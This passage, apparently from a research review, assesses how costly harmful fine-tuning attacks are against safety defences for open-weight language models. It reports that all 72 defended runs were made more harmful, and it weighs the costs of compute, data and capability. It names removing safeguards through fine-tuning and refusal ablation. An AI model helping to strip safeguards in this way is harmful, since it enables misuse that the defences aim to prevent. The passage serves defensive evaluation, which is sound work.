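- **Steps and compute**, with the learning rate and other settings that suit the attacker best.
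- **Data**, including whether public examples are enough or the attacker needs rare expert material.
- **Skill**, which mostly means whether standard training code works or someone has to understand the defence.
- **Lost ability**, both in the attacked model and in the defended model before any attack.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, measured part of this with what they call cost curves. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. They recorded harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run, and attacked undefended models in the same way. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. This counts even small increases in StrongREJECT score, the smallest being 0.022, but the average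 increase was 0.372. In most of the runs, harmfulness began to rise after about as much training as in the undefended model, which suggests that the defences added little delay.

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment did much better on one model, Zephyr-7B, where the StrongREJECT score never exceeded 0.069. But the defence had already reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425, so honest users would also get a less capable model. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful but less capable model.

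The twentyfold increase in *DETER* is still small in absolute terms, since training a one-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens would cost roughly four cents in computing time at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note of their own result that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and knowledge to run thousands, at little extra cost.

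### When a modest cost matters

Adding a modest cost to harmful fine-tuning can prevent accidents and deter casual attackers, as Rosati and colleagues argue, but it deters them only until someone publishes a copy of the model with the safeguards removed. If an attack costs $100 and 10,000 people download the result, it costs one cent per person.

The cost of data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker than the cost of computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect than this relatively harmless substitute. This favours filtering over refusal-based defences, because the examples of compliance an attacker needs to undo refusals are available in public datasets. But a defence cannot make misuse more expensive than the attacker's cheapest alternative, which may be refusal ablation or an undefended model of similar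 ability.

Adding an alignment-stage defence is still reasonable if it leaves the model's ordinary abilities intact, since even modest protection may be worth some extra training. But a developer might publish a model it would otherwise have hosted because a short test made the safeguards look durable. Tse and colleagues note that such tests can mislead reviewers, and a mistaken release is permanent. A developer can avoid much of this danger by basing the decision on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and counting the defence only if strong attacks by outside testers have failed to remove it.
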